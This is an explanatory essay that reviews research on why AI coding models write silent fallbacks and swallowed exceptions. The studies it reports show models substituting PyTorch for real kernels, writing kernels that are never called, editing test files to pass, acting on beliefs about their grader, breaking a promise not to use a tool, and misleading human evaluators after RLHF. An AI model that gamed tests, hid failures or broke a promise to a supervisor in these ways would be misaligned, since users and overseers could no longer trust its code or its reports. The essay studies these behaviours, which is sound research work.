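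Suppose a crash scores 0, a wrong answer 0.1 and a pass 1. In the worked example, the average reward for a fallback whose operation has failed rises from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.37. On hard tasks, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this small change. If all 16 attempts fail, 15 by crashing and one by returning a wrong value, pass-or-fail scoring gives every attempt an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. With partial credit, the attempt that returned a wrong value gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as if it had been the only one to solve the task.

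Baronio and colleagues tried giving Kevin some reward for kernels that compiled or ran, but dropped the idea after the model began to produce kernels that compiled without being correct. Tehrani and colleagues and Liu, Xu and colleagues also give no credit for incorrect output, so recent kernel training is less likely than CodeRL to encourage code that runs even if it is wrong. The large companies have not made public what they use for general coding.

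A score based on the share of tests passed can bring back the incentive to write fallbacks. If ten tests share one process and the program crashes while loading its exchange rates, all ten fail. A program with a fallback might fail only the test that uses a foreign currency and score 0.9. Running each test separately doesn't help if every test has to load the rates. *MusaCoder* (2026), a system for training kernel-writing models, includes the share of randomised tests passed in its reward. It avoids this problem for kernels by counting any use of a forbidden PyTorch fallback as a complete failure.

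### How often kernel models cheat

Other researchers have since counted how often kernel-writing models use PyTorch instead of a custom kernel. They seldom separate `try`/`except` wrappers from other methods, so their figures are evidence about substitution in general. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists one common pattern in which a model writes a real CUDA kernel but calls a simpler implementation instead. Tehrani and colleagues describe a similar trick, "Ghost Optimization", in which the code always falls back to the original operation.

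In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tricks inflate test results for kernels written in Triton, a simpler language than CUDA. They first counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts gave the right output. Then they counted again, also requiring that the model's own kernel did the computation, which they checked using fixed rules and a second language model's judgement. Level 1 tasks involve one operation, and Level 2 tasks combine several.

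| Model | Training for kernels | Level 1: right output | Level 1: real kernel | Level 2: right output | Level 2: real kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 25% | 23% | 56% | 0% |
| KernelLLM | Imitation | 34% | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| AutoTriton | Imitation, then RL | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| TritonRL before RL | Imitation | 60% | 54% | 67% | 13% |
| TritonRL after RL | Imitation, then RL with the check | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |

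Judged only on whether its output was correct, AutoTriton solved 94% of the Level 2 tasks, but it wrote a real kernel for only 1%. Its RL training rewarded correct output and checked only superficially that the code contained a Triton kernel.

The other rows are evidence against RL being the only cause. Qwen3-8B had no training for kernels, yet it relied on a shortcut in every Level 2 task it appeared to solve. Woo and colleagues found that KernelLLM and AutoTriton both wrote more functionally invalid code than the models they had started from. KernelLLM learned only by imitating examples, so imitation can evidently teach models to take shortcuts too.

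RL with the check raised TritonRL's share of real kernels on both levels. The gap between its rate of correct output and its rate of real kernels fell from 6 to 3 percentage points on Level 1 but stayed at 54 on Level 2. The RL tasks were all Level 1-type tasks, so the training may not have generalised to harder ones.

Dr. Kernel offers a more direct comparison, because its team trained with and without a check that at least one of the model's kernels had run. The check cut the rate of hacking from about 20% to about 3%, so in this setting the score had a large effect on how often the model cheated. The same team found hacks in about 10% of AutoTriton's code on Level 1. AutoTriton's developers had scored code 0 if it lacked the marker that declares a Triton kernel. The model met this rule by writing a kernel with the marker and never calling it.

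*StitchCUDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of RL, because it compares versions of one model in the same agent system. The agents had 15 rounds for each of 50 tasks and were told not to cheat. CUDA experts looked for two kinds of cheating, PyTorch-only code and hard-coded output. Qwen3-32B cheated at least once on 10 tasks without RL, on 16 after RL that rewarded only correctness and speed, and on 8 after RL that also penalised cheating and scored the quality of the code.

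The test-reward explanation predicts this order, but the difference between 10 and 16 tasks out of 50 could easily be chance. The paper is also inconsistent about the model trained on correctness and speed. Its text gives 10 tasks, but its counts by level add up to 16. If 10 is right, there was no increase.

Kevin cheated on 22 of the 50 tasks, and on 4 of them in every round, despite training under the ban on PyTorch functions and `try` blocks. Li and colleagues conclude that such format checks don't work on their own, because loose rules miss subtle tricks such as hard-coded output and strict rules reject correct programs. Kevin started from a different base model, so its higher count is a less reliable measure of the effect of RL.

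Some of the larger figures for reward hacking concern behaviour other than silent fallbacks. In the early training of *CUDA-L1* (2025), 82 of 250 kernels exploited a loophole in how the benchmark measured time. This shows how readily models trained with RL exploit flaws in scoring, but those kernels did not necessarily hide any failures.

### From GPU kernels to everyday code

The kernel experiments show that a test-based score can make a model write fallbacks, but not that such scores are the reason large commercial models write so many in ordinary applications. Kevin's early models wrote their fallbacks with the same `try`/`except` pattern that developers complain about.

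The biggest difference is that a kernel task comes with a correct program the model can fall back on. A request for a price lookup comes with no working version, so the model has to fall back on a guessed value, such as 0 or an empty list. Decent tests will usually reject the guess, so q is much lower and the gain from a fallback may be close to zero.

The model's strength also affects whether training favours fallbacks. Baronio and colleagues saw wrapped kernels in a 7-billion-parameter model that could hardly do the task. Commercial models are far more capable, and on most ordinary tasks some of their honest attempts will pass and earn reward alongside the fallback. But a company gains little from training on tasks its model already solves, so it has reason to include hard ones. Before Tehrani and colleagues trained GPT-5, it wrote a correct kernel for only 43.7% of the problems. Even a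 strong model can therefore produce groups of attempts in which every honest one fails.

The kernel results fit some everyday fallbacks better than others. Kevin's wrappers covered broken code, much as an agent might hide an error about a missing table. But Karpathy complained about handlers for exceptions that will almost never occur. If an operation fails once in 10,000 attempts and the default passes 30% of the time, the handler adds three passes per 100,000 attempts. So small a difference would have almost no effect on training. For RL on tests to explain these handlers, the model would have to learn the habit where it noticeably raises reward and then apply it where it doesn't. It might do so by copying a pattern without regard to the operation inside it, or through reward-seeking, a more general tendency to write what it predicts its grader will reward.

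Parris hypothesizes that swallowed exceptions and fallbacks score well because training often rewards scripts that run to completion in a simple sandbox. In this hypothesis, however, human raters give the scores. The AIRA comparison can't separate the effect of the sandbox from that of the raters, because it examined finished code and did not follow any model through training.

Direct evidence would come from a training run on ordinary software that tracked how often the model caught, hid or reported errors as its score rose, but no such run seems to have been published. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent training method for ordinary software, in which agents learn to repair real bugs in open-source projects. A repair that passes the project's tests earns 3 points. Three smaller terms reward the agent for writing tests that detect wrong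 repairs, editing the right place and reproducing the bug first. Together these terms can change the score by at most 2.6 points, so a repair that passes always outscores one that fails.

None of the four terms concerns how the repair handles errors. A repair that hid an error and still passed would earn the full 3 points. The agent's own tests might discourage some fallbacks, because the agent earns credit when they catch wrong repairs and loses it when they accept them. After supervised fine-tuning, this RL raised the share of bugs fixed at the first attempt from 35.2% to 43.0% on 270 problems kept out of the training. That result does not show whether the RL changed how many errors the agents hid.

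## Whether models write defensive code because they think a grader wants it

After reinforcement learning with test-based rewards, a model might add needless error handlers out of habit or because it expects a grader to reward them. The second explanation is called reward-seeking.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A belief here is information from training that the model can repeat when asked and that may affect what it does. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used error handling as one of their three test cases.

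A model can score well without seeking reward. The summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) on OpenAI's alignment blog gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests with `pytest.mark.skip`, which tells the testing tool to skip them. Training could build that habit without the model representing a grader.

A model would write the shop's price function with the same `return 0` whether it was acting from habit or seeking reward. Convincing it that graders want errors to surface should distinguish the two explanations, because a reward-seeking model should start letting the error through, while a model acting from habit should change little.

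Models sometimes act on guesses about graders. Højmark and colleagues studied checkpoints from an RL run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one evaluation, the user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint returned 4. In another case, a model added irrelevant string-handling code because a hidden grading script checked for it.

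The researchers picked these examples by hand, but the behaviour was common on tasks meant to provoke it. Two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Such reasoning is still a poor measure of what causes the behaviour, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it, or discuss a grader at length and then do something else.

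### How to change a model's belief about its grader

The easiest way to test whether a model writes defensive code to please a grader is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues tried this and found that models may treat the statement as a test of their loyalty. When the user's message contained the conflict, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. When the researchers put a one-line label containing `subtle_bug` before the message, the differences became −9 and −5 points.

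They therefore put the belief into the model's weights, using a method they call contrastive synthetic document finetuning. For defensive code, with users as the rival authority, it works like this:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers defensive code, and another in which users prefer code that fails fast.
2. A language model turns each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. Each set contains about 10 million tokens.
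3. The researchers finetune one copy of the model on both sets, using ordinary next-token prediction.
4. They finetune a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, so that the grader prefers failing fast and users prefer defensive code.
5. Both copies do the same programming tasks, with nothing about these preferences in the prompt. The researchers count how often each copy writes defensive code.

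Højmark and colleagues added the second authority because of a problem in their early experiments. A model that learns only that the grader prefers defensive code may infer that users prefer it too, and write it for their sake. They saw this kind of inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required a certain coding style, the model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences makes that inference much harder.

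The documents describe what the authorities want and avoid describing how AI models behave, because a model could simply imitate the behaviour described. An earlier experiment by Anthropic used documents that did describe model behaviour, including a set about a fictional Claude that is driven to maximise reward and prone to reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues also kept the authorities' sets of documents within about 500 tokens of each other in length, so that no authority had an advantage from having more text.

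The four authorities were the grader, the worldwide community of people who use AI to write code, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European Union law, the "Digital Code Clarity Act". The law was a control, because a coding model has little reason to care about it. The other two style comparisons were list comprehensions versus explicit loops (two ways to build a list in Python) and double versus single quotation marks.

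In the study, defensive code wraps an operation in `try` and `except`, catches specific exceptions and returns a fallback. The alternative stops with an `assert` or `raise` when a condition fails. This is close to the difference between a silent fallback and failing fast, but the code recommended in the study's documents is tidier than the code developers complain about. One document, an invented company style guide, recommends catching specific errors, logging them and returning `None`, and discourages `except Exception` followed by `return None`. The recommended version is often still a silent fallback, but a model that followed the guide would write better code than the shop's price function.

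### Measuring the gap

The measure is the difference between the two copies. Let R be the share of a copy's solutions that use defensive code, and let D be the rival authority. Then

gap = logit R(grader prefers defensive, D prefers fail-fast) − logit R(grader prefers fail-fast, D prefers defensive)

where logit R = ln(R ÷ (1 − R)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader, and a gap of 0 means that swapping the preferences made no difference.

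Suppose each copy writes 300 solutions. The copy whose grader prefers defensive code uses it in 240 of them, and the other copy uses it in 150. The researchers add one imaginary solution of each kind so that a rate of 0% or 100% doesn't produce an infinite result. This makes the odds 241 to 61 and 151 to 151, so the gap in log odds is ln(241/61) − ln(1), or about 1.37. The original rates, 80% and 50%, differ by 30 percentage points.

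Log-odds are useful when a style is already very common or very rare. A rate of 98% can rise by only 2 points, however strongly the model responds to its grader. But log-odds make small changes near 0% or 100% look large. Without the added solutions, a rise from 98% to 99.5% gives a log-odds gap of 1.40, slightly larger than the gap for the 30-point difference in the example.

### Testing the method on models with a known preference

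Højmark and colleagues first checked whether the method could identify a preference they had planted. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, work in folders of documents where users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership had incompatible preferences. They told it to please one of these authorities, kept the sessions in which it did, and rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that authority appeared to be its own goal. They then finetuned three models on these sessions, one to please each authority.

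On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three models, both for defensive code and for the other two styles. It was less successful with the model trained to please users on the other three sets of tasks. There, the model slightly favoured the grader's preferences on average across the three styles. For defensive code alone, it still favoured users' preferences on two of those three sets.

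The researchers blame the training of that model. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, so the training had to overcome an existing preference, and it did move the model towards users in every set of tasks. That explanation is reasonable, but the method still ranked the authorities correctly across all the tasks for only two of the three test models.

One transcript shows how a belief can lead a model to write needless error handling. The model devoted to OpenAI's leadership, which had read that the leadership preferred `try` and `except`, was asked to replace the word "bad" with "good" in a list of sentences. It reasoned that the company's board expected code that handled errors gracefully, and planned to go through the function "layer by layer", giving each layer its own `try` and `except` and adding a fallback for anything else. The planned code closely resembles the code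 in Karpathy's parody, but the model was trying to please a company's leadership, not a grader.

### Sensitivity to the grader rose during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, from early to late in an RL run that trained o3 for capability. None of them had received safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The experiment used 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three coding styles and two directions, for a total of 144. Each copy then did 14 sets of coding tasks.

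Averaged over the three styles and the 14 sets, the gap in favour of the grader rose between the early and late checkpoints against every rival. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to whatever the documents described. Højmark and colleagues express their confidence as the probability that the late checkpoint's gap was larger than the early one's:

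| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after a promise not to use a tool | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Programming exercises done as an agent | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

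These figures are the probability that the gap between grader and users grew, and they don't measure how much it grew. The 0.171 means that the gap probably shrank on the ethical dilemmas.

The weak results for programming exercises matter most here because those tasks most resemble everyday use of a coding agent. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the rise was smaller for them. They suggest that ordinary exercises may provoke less reward-seeking, or that models recall the documents less often while doing them.

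The average also gives a lot of weight to unusual situations. Ten of the 14 sets put the model in a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a safety report, and scored only the style of the code it wrote along the way. The researchers added them because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. In 20 of the 30 comparisons with the grader in these sets, the probability of a rise was above 0.95. This is good evidence that RL increased sensitivity to the grader in some situations, but weaker evidence that it did so when o3 was writing a web shop.

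The probabilities are also more precise than the experiment warrants. Each result comes from a single finetuned copy, so the probabilities account for chance in the sampled solutions but not in the finetuning. In a separate check on a smaller model, the researchers repeated one finetuning run five times, and the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. But the five runs shared most of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably have varied more.

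Højmark and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise. It remained when they used plain percentages instead of log-odds, and when they compared answers with similar lengths of reasoning. Later checkpoints did mention the documents more often, with the share rising from about 1% to 11% among the longest answers on the ten added sets. When they kept only answers that recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still rose, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. But that filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten added sets.

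A harder problem is that the checkpoints seldom weighed one authority against another. Their reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, which almost never came up. In one transcript, the late checkpoint used single quotation marks after its reasoning mentioned the grader's preference for them but not the OpenAI leadership's preference for double ones. It can hardly have chosen the grader over the leadership if it considered only one preference.

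The researchers argue that selective recall is a sign of what a model cares about. Their model devoted to OpenAI's leadership could state the preference of EU law only 27% of the time after reading about both. A copy that read only the documents about EU law stated it correctly every time, which shows that the documents were learnable. It is less certain whether the o3 checkpoints forgot users for the same reason, since programmers' writing about code also mentions tests and graders more often than European law.

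### Defensive code by itself

Højmark and colleagues average the o3 results after finetuning across the three styles. That average would have gone up even if sensitivity had risen sharply for list comprehensions and quotation marks but not at all for error handling, so it doesn't establish a rise for defensive code specifically.

Their evidence that the styles change together comes from other models. For gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 (an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) and versions of both with further training, they compared the lead that the grader or another target authority had over each of three rivals. Within a model, if the target's lead over one rival was large for list comprehensions, it tended to be large for defensive code too. Most of the correlations for the models with planted preferences were close to 1, though one of the nine was only 0.54. Each correlation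 rests on three points, and finding the same weakest rival for every style doesn't guarantee that all three styles changed equally during o3's training.

The rate of defensive code before any finetuning may be more informative for the dispute over fallbacks. On the short Python tasks, Højmark and colleagues found that this rate was similarly close to one extreme, 0% or 100%, at all four checkpoints, but never reached it. So this stretch of RL did not turn a model that rarely wrote defensive code into one that usually did. Either the model already had the habit at the early checkpoint (if the rate was near 100%), or RL had not created it by the late one (if the rate was near 0%).

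This counts against the idea that capability training steadily adds handlers, but only for short tasks in one run. The early checkpoint had already been through some RL, so the comparison can't show what happened earlier in training. Short tasks also don't give the agent any error messages that it could hide.

In the coding task that began with a promise, Kimi K2.5 wrote almost no `try` and `except`, no matter which authority the documents said preferred them. Its reasoning mentioned the documents in only about 1% of answers, so they had little chance to influence it. The near-zero rate also shows how strongly error handling depends on the task.

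### Models that learned to cheat on unit tests

The link to RL on tests is most direct in two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained separately. Redwood rewarded gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 when their code passed unit tests, without checking how it passed. Both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

Højmark and colleagues then applied their method to each model and its original version. For list comprehensions on the short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The gap for defensive code also widened in both models. Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b had learned to seek reward faster and more openly, which fits its larger change.

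The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had learned more than that one trick. RL on tests with an exploitable flaw can evidently make a model's error handling depend more on what it thinks its grader wants. But a model that believed its grader preferred code that fails fast would write fewer fallbacks after this training.

Learning to cheat also did not make Kimi K2.5 write more exception handlers in every setting. In the task with the promise, both the original model and the version that cheated used almost no `try` and `except`. Editing a test file makes a fallback unnecessary, so this result provides little evidence about training in which a fallback is the easier way to pass.

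### Finishing the task or admitting failure

A model that writes a silent fallback may also be choosing to appear to finish a task rather than admit that it failed. Højmark and colleagues tested something closer to this choice in an experiment on honesty. An agent needed a file-editing tool to complete its coding task, but could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other had read the reverse.

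The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late checkpoint also responded much more strongly than the early one in a second test, where the model had to falsify a report to avoid bad consequences.

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any of the documents, as one would expect if it already assumed that graders reward completion. An agent with that assumption has a motive to hide a failure. But the early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents. The researchers suspect that both sets drew attention to honesty in general, which would make any comparison with the original rate unreliable. The task also involved breaking an explicit promise,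 and few users make an agent promise to report its errors.

### What models believe about real graders

The researchers invented all the preferences they taught these models. Their results show that a belief about a grader can change how a model handles errors, but they aren't evidence that real graders reward fallbacks or that models believe they do.

The method can't easily reveal whether o3 learned from its training that graders like defensive code. If it did, both copies would start with that belief, and taking the difference between them would remove most of its effect. For the same reason, the method is good at measuring how much the model cares about its grader, whatever it first thought the grader wanted.

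*Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the researchers' post on the forum LessWrong, says that the three styles are neutral, so a model has no reason to expect a grader to prefer either side. That is plausible for quotation marks, which never affect whether a program works, but less so for error handling, because a default value can turn a failed test into a pass. A model could have learned from such cases that graders reward fallbacks, and then added them where they make no difference. This would explain the handlers for almost impossible errors that Karpathy described, but nobody seems to have shown that a model holds this belief.

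Reward-seeking can explain what developers see only if it also operates when they use the model, and an ordinary user's project usually has no grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may reason about graders when a task resembles its training environments, as many coding tasks do. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the effect is weaker when people use the models. A comment under the LessWrong post quotes the company's system card (a published safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes an experiment that suppressed internal activity associated with awareness of a grader. This reduced three behaviours that graders seemed to encourage, and it also lowered the reward.

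According to the quoted passages, the effects were mostly superficial changes to style and presentation. These could include needless handlers, though the comment doesn't name the three behaviours. Anthropic also found less of this activity in real use than in the relevant training environments. When it made those environments look more like real use, some of the coding behaviours changed considerably, while awareness of the grader fell modestly at most. Anthropic concluded that something besides awareness of the grader was also affecting how the models wrote code.

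## How human ratings can favour code that runs without errors

A model can learn to write fallbacks without reasoning about its grader, as long as they score highly often enough. Preference training makes this easier than pass-or-fail tests do. A pass-or-fail test gives 0 both to a program that crashes and to one that returns a wrong total, but a person comparing the two may well prefer the wrong total.

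### From judgements to a reward

Raters only choose the better of two answers, so developers need a way to turn choices into scores. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that infers the strength of contestants from the results of paired contests. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, use it to rank coding models by users' votes. In preference training the contestants are the answers themselves. If program A has reward a and program B has reward b, the chance that a rater prefers A is

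P = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Only the difference between the rewards matters, and rearranging the formula gives it directly:

a − b = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

Developers train the reward model so that its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose two versions of the shop's checkout both contain the misspelt table name. One catches the exception and prints a total of 0, while the other stops with "no such table: product". Raters who only run the code prefer, 80% of the time, the version that doesn't crash. The reward gap in favour of the fallback is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.39.

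Suppose that 30% of the raters read the handler, realise what it hides, and prefer the crashing version 80% of the time. The overall preference for the fallback then falls to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, and the gap falls to 0.49.

How much a gap changes the model depends on a second part of the training. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting away from its starting point, to stop it from chasing flaws in the reward model. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, then for two programs that differ only in the fallback,

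new odds of the fallback = old odds × e^(gap ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take a model that starts by writing the fallback in 20% of its attempts, and set β to 1:

| Raters who read the handler | Overall preference for the fallback | Reward gap | Fallback rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 | 50% |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| All | 20% | −1.39 | 6% |

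Halving the penalty raises the first two rates to 80% and 40%. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a minority of careful raters weakens the incentive without removing it.

In the example, the code fails while the rater is watching. If the table name were correct, both versions would print the same total, and a rater who only ran them would have no reason to prefer either. Tests wouldn't distinguish them either, but a rater can also read the code. One rater may think a `try` block around a database call looks professional and choose that version, even though the handler never runs, while another may find it cluttered and choose the other version.

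The reward model could also extend raters' preference to programs they never compared. It typically scores a program's text without running it, so it has to rely on textual features that were more common in the programs raters preferred. If programs with `except` often won because their rivals had crashed, the reward model might score any program with `except` higher. The argument that human ratings cause silent fallbacks depends heavily on whether real reward models do this, which is an empirical question.

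### The Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis

Parris, whose scanner found more swallowed exceptions in AI code than in human code, gives the fullest version of the human-rater explanation and calls it the "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, raters penalise a crash much more heavily than a wrong or degraded result. Over many rounds of training, this pushes the model towards code that looks correct under the conditions a rater is likely to try. Errors in AI code should therefore tend to hide failures rather than occur at random.

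The idea came from Parris's work on company systems, where AI agents had put silent exception handlers into hundreds of functions in the code that keeps audit records. Parris also connects it with earlier writing on how human feedback can train models to continue when they should stop. That writing mainly concerned evasive answers in conversation, so it is an analogy for code rather than direct evidence.

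Parris's comparison of AI and human files only partly fits this prediction, because the excess in the AI files was mostly in swallowed exceptions. Parris accepts that the data don't support the strongest version of the prediction, in which AI code would do worse on every check, and makes a narrower claim, mainly about exception handling.

The narrower claim is equally consistent with RL on tests. Weak tests and hurried raters both favour programs that return something, so either could lead models to swallow more exceptions. Pretraining could have the same effect if the models learned from code with more handlers than the human files in the comparison. Parris lists a controlled comparison of base models with models trained on human feedback among the three most important next steps, which implies that the causal part of the hypothesis is still untested.

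The timing slightly favours the preference-training explanation, because preference training was already widely used by 2023, well before RL on checkable rewards spread in 2025. But if error handlers did become more common in 2025, preference training would explain the rise only if something else had also changed.

### Programs that convince their evaluators

The most relevant experiment on how people judge programs is two years old. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small code model, on programming-competition problems. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training that uses RL.) Ten computer science or electronic engineering students then judged whether the model's programs were correct. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own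 tests.

Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings of code to train a reward model, so they built a stand-in. In a pilot study, their evaluators had mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. They therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, out of an average of 34, and 0 to any other program. This score correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators and higher than the 0.49 for the full set of tests.

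After the training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were hardly any more likely to be correct. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% afterwards. They spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. When the researchers used the full set of tests as the reward instead, the model solved more problems and misled the evaluators far less often.

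The evaluators often began by looking for lines that might raise an exception on unusual inputs, such as reading past the end of a list. The trained model wrote fewer of these lines, so its wrong programs lacked the faults that evaluators knew how to spot. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the evaluators relied on their own simple tests. In the examples that Wen and colleagues describe, the evaluators ran three to five tests, and the wrong programs passed them all.

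The model could remove a visible crash by swallowing the exception, but it could also check the length of the list first or choose a different algorithm. Wen and colleagues don't count how often it used each method. The experiment shows that training on a good imitation of human approval can remove the errors people look for while leaving the program wrong, but not that the model learned to hide errors at run time.

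The experiment also makes the two main explanations harder to separate. Its reward came from running unit tests, so it is a case of RL on tests, but the test suite was weak by design. If raters check code by running it once or twice, their judgements create much the same incentive as a weak test suite, because a default value is more likely to pass two easy tests than thirty-four. A company could therefore switch between raters and tests and leave the incentive to write fallbacks largely unchanged.

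The study was small. Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes after the training, but the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The problems were also self-contained puzzles, whereas the silent fallbacks that annoy developers tend to appear in applications with databases, files and web services.

### What raters and model judges prefer

Zhuo and colleagues collected votes on code that is closer to everyday work, including websites, games and scientific programs. A user of their BigCodeArena platform writes a request, receives programs from two unnamed models, and sees both run before voting. Users can click through the results and edit the code. Over five months in 2025, the platform recorded more than 14,000 coding conversations involving ten models. The model rankings use only the 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and ran some code.

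The researchers built the platform because people are bad at judging code by reading it. In one of their examples, two programs for a photo gallery both look reasonable as text, but only one produces a working gallery when run. Running the code helps voters catch faults like that. But it may make silent fallbacks harder to catch, because a fallback keeps the visible output looking normal. If a shop page can't reach its database, a version that fills the page with invented products looks finished, while a version that fails fast shows an error message. Users who test the page carefully may notice that the products are fake, but those who only glance at the two screens probably won't.

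BigCodeArena invites voters to give an overall verdict and to rate correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and interface design. None of these distinguishes a program that worked from one that hid a failure. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), a study of training methods, covers six kinds of preference but has no separate category for error handling. Two of the six assume that people prefer simple and concise code, which suggests that raters might even dislike needless error handlers.

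In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 experienced programmers compare 2,944 pairs of Python programs and rate each pair on a six-point scale. The comparisons concerned comments, modularity, complexity and readability. Comparing similar pairs that differed only in their exception handling would show fairly directly whether raters favour swallowed exceptions. No published study seems to have done this, whether with people, reward models or language models as the judges, so the claim that raters favour them rests on a plausible argument and on evidence about related habits.

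Companies increasingly use language models as judges in place of people, and Parris ran a small test of one. The model, MiniMax-M2, inspected some of the company code that had inspired the hypothesis, using the same list of checks as the scanner. On three single files, the scanner failed 22 checks in total, and the model passed 17 of those 22:

| File | Checks the scanner failed | Of these, checks the model passed |
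|---|---|---|
| `critic_infrastructure.py` | 7 | 2 |
| `deliberation.py` | 7 | 7 |
| `startup.py` | 8 | 8 |

Parris concludes that the tendency to suppress failures affects how models evaluate code as well as how they write it. The paper's headline figure is 44 scanner findings for every finding by the model. That ratio matches the result for one folder of 28 files, where the scanner reported 222 findings and the model reported 5. In a scan of the whole project, the scanner reported 3,297 findings and the model reported none, but the prompt had truncated the code.

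Three files and one model are too few for a general conclusion. Parris also treats the scanner's unchecked findings as correct. Most importantly, the test doesn't compare hidden failures with other kinds of fault, so it can't show whether a model that overlooks 17 hidden failures favours code that hides its errors or just overlooks most faults.

Other research suggests that model judges are unreliable and can be too strict as well as too lenient. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements, the opposite of MiniMax-M2's leniency. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes such judges' verdicts as sensitive to the choice of model, task format and prompt wording. A different prompt might have changed Parris's result considerably.

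Some known biases of LLM judges could favour needless exception handlers. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) lists preferences for longer answers and for the judge's own answers. A handler makes a program longer, and if AI code contains more swallowed exceptions than human code, a handler may also make the program look more like the judge's own output.

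In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took correct and incorrect human-written solutions to 200 problems in each of five programming languages, made superficial changes that didn't affect what the code did, and asked six models whether it was correct. Adding a comment that read "correct code" misled every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 19.3% of the incorrect Python programs without the comment and 34.7% with it.

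The change most like a needless exception handler was a dummy function that the program never called. With it added, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 43.2% of wrong Python programs, up from 36.5%. GPT-4o instead rejected more programs, both correct and wrong. Useless code can evidently change a judge's verdict, but the direction depends on the judge. None of the six changes added an exception handler, so we can only guess how a pointless `try` block would affect the verdict.

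A company may not be able to fix the habit by telling its judge to prefer code that fails fast, because models don't always choose code in the style they say they prefer. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 models to choose between two coding styles described in words, and then between two programs written in those styles. The models often picked one style in words and the opposite one in code. Qwen3-8B's choice of code matched its stated choice 90% of the time, but when the researchers swapped the order of the options, it always chose the one in the same position as before.

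Most of the models also gave ratings at the extremes of the scale, while the experts' ratings were more evenly spread. In preference training, the Bradley-Terry formula turns extreme ratings into large reward gaps. If people preferred a fallback 62% of the time, the gap would be 0.49, but if a judge model preferred it 95% of the time, the gap would be 2.94. A judge model could therefore turn a mild human preference for tidy output into a strong incentive.

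### Acceptance by users

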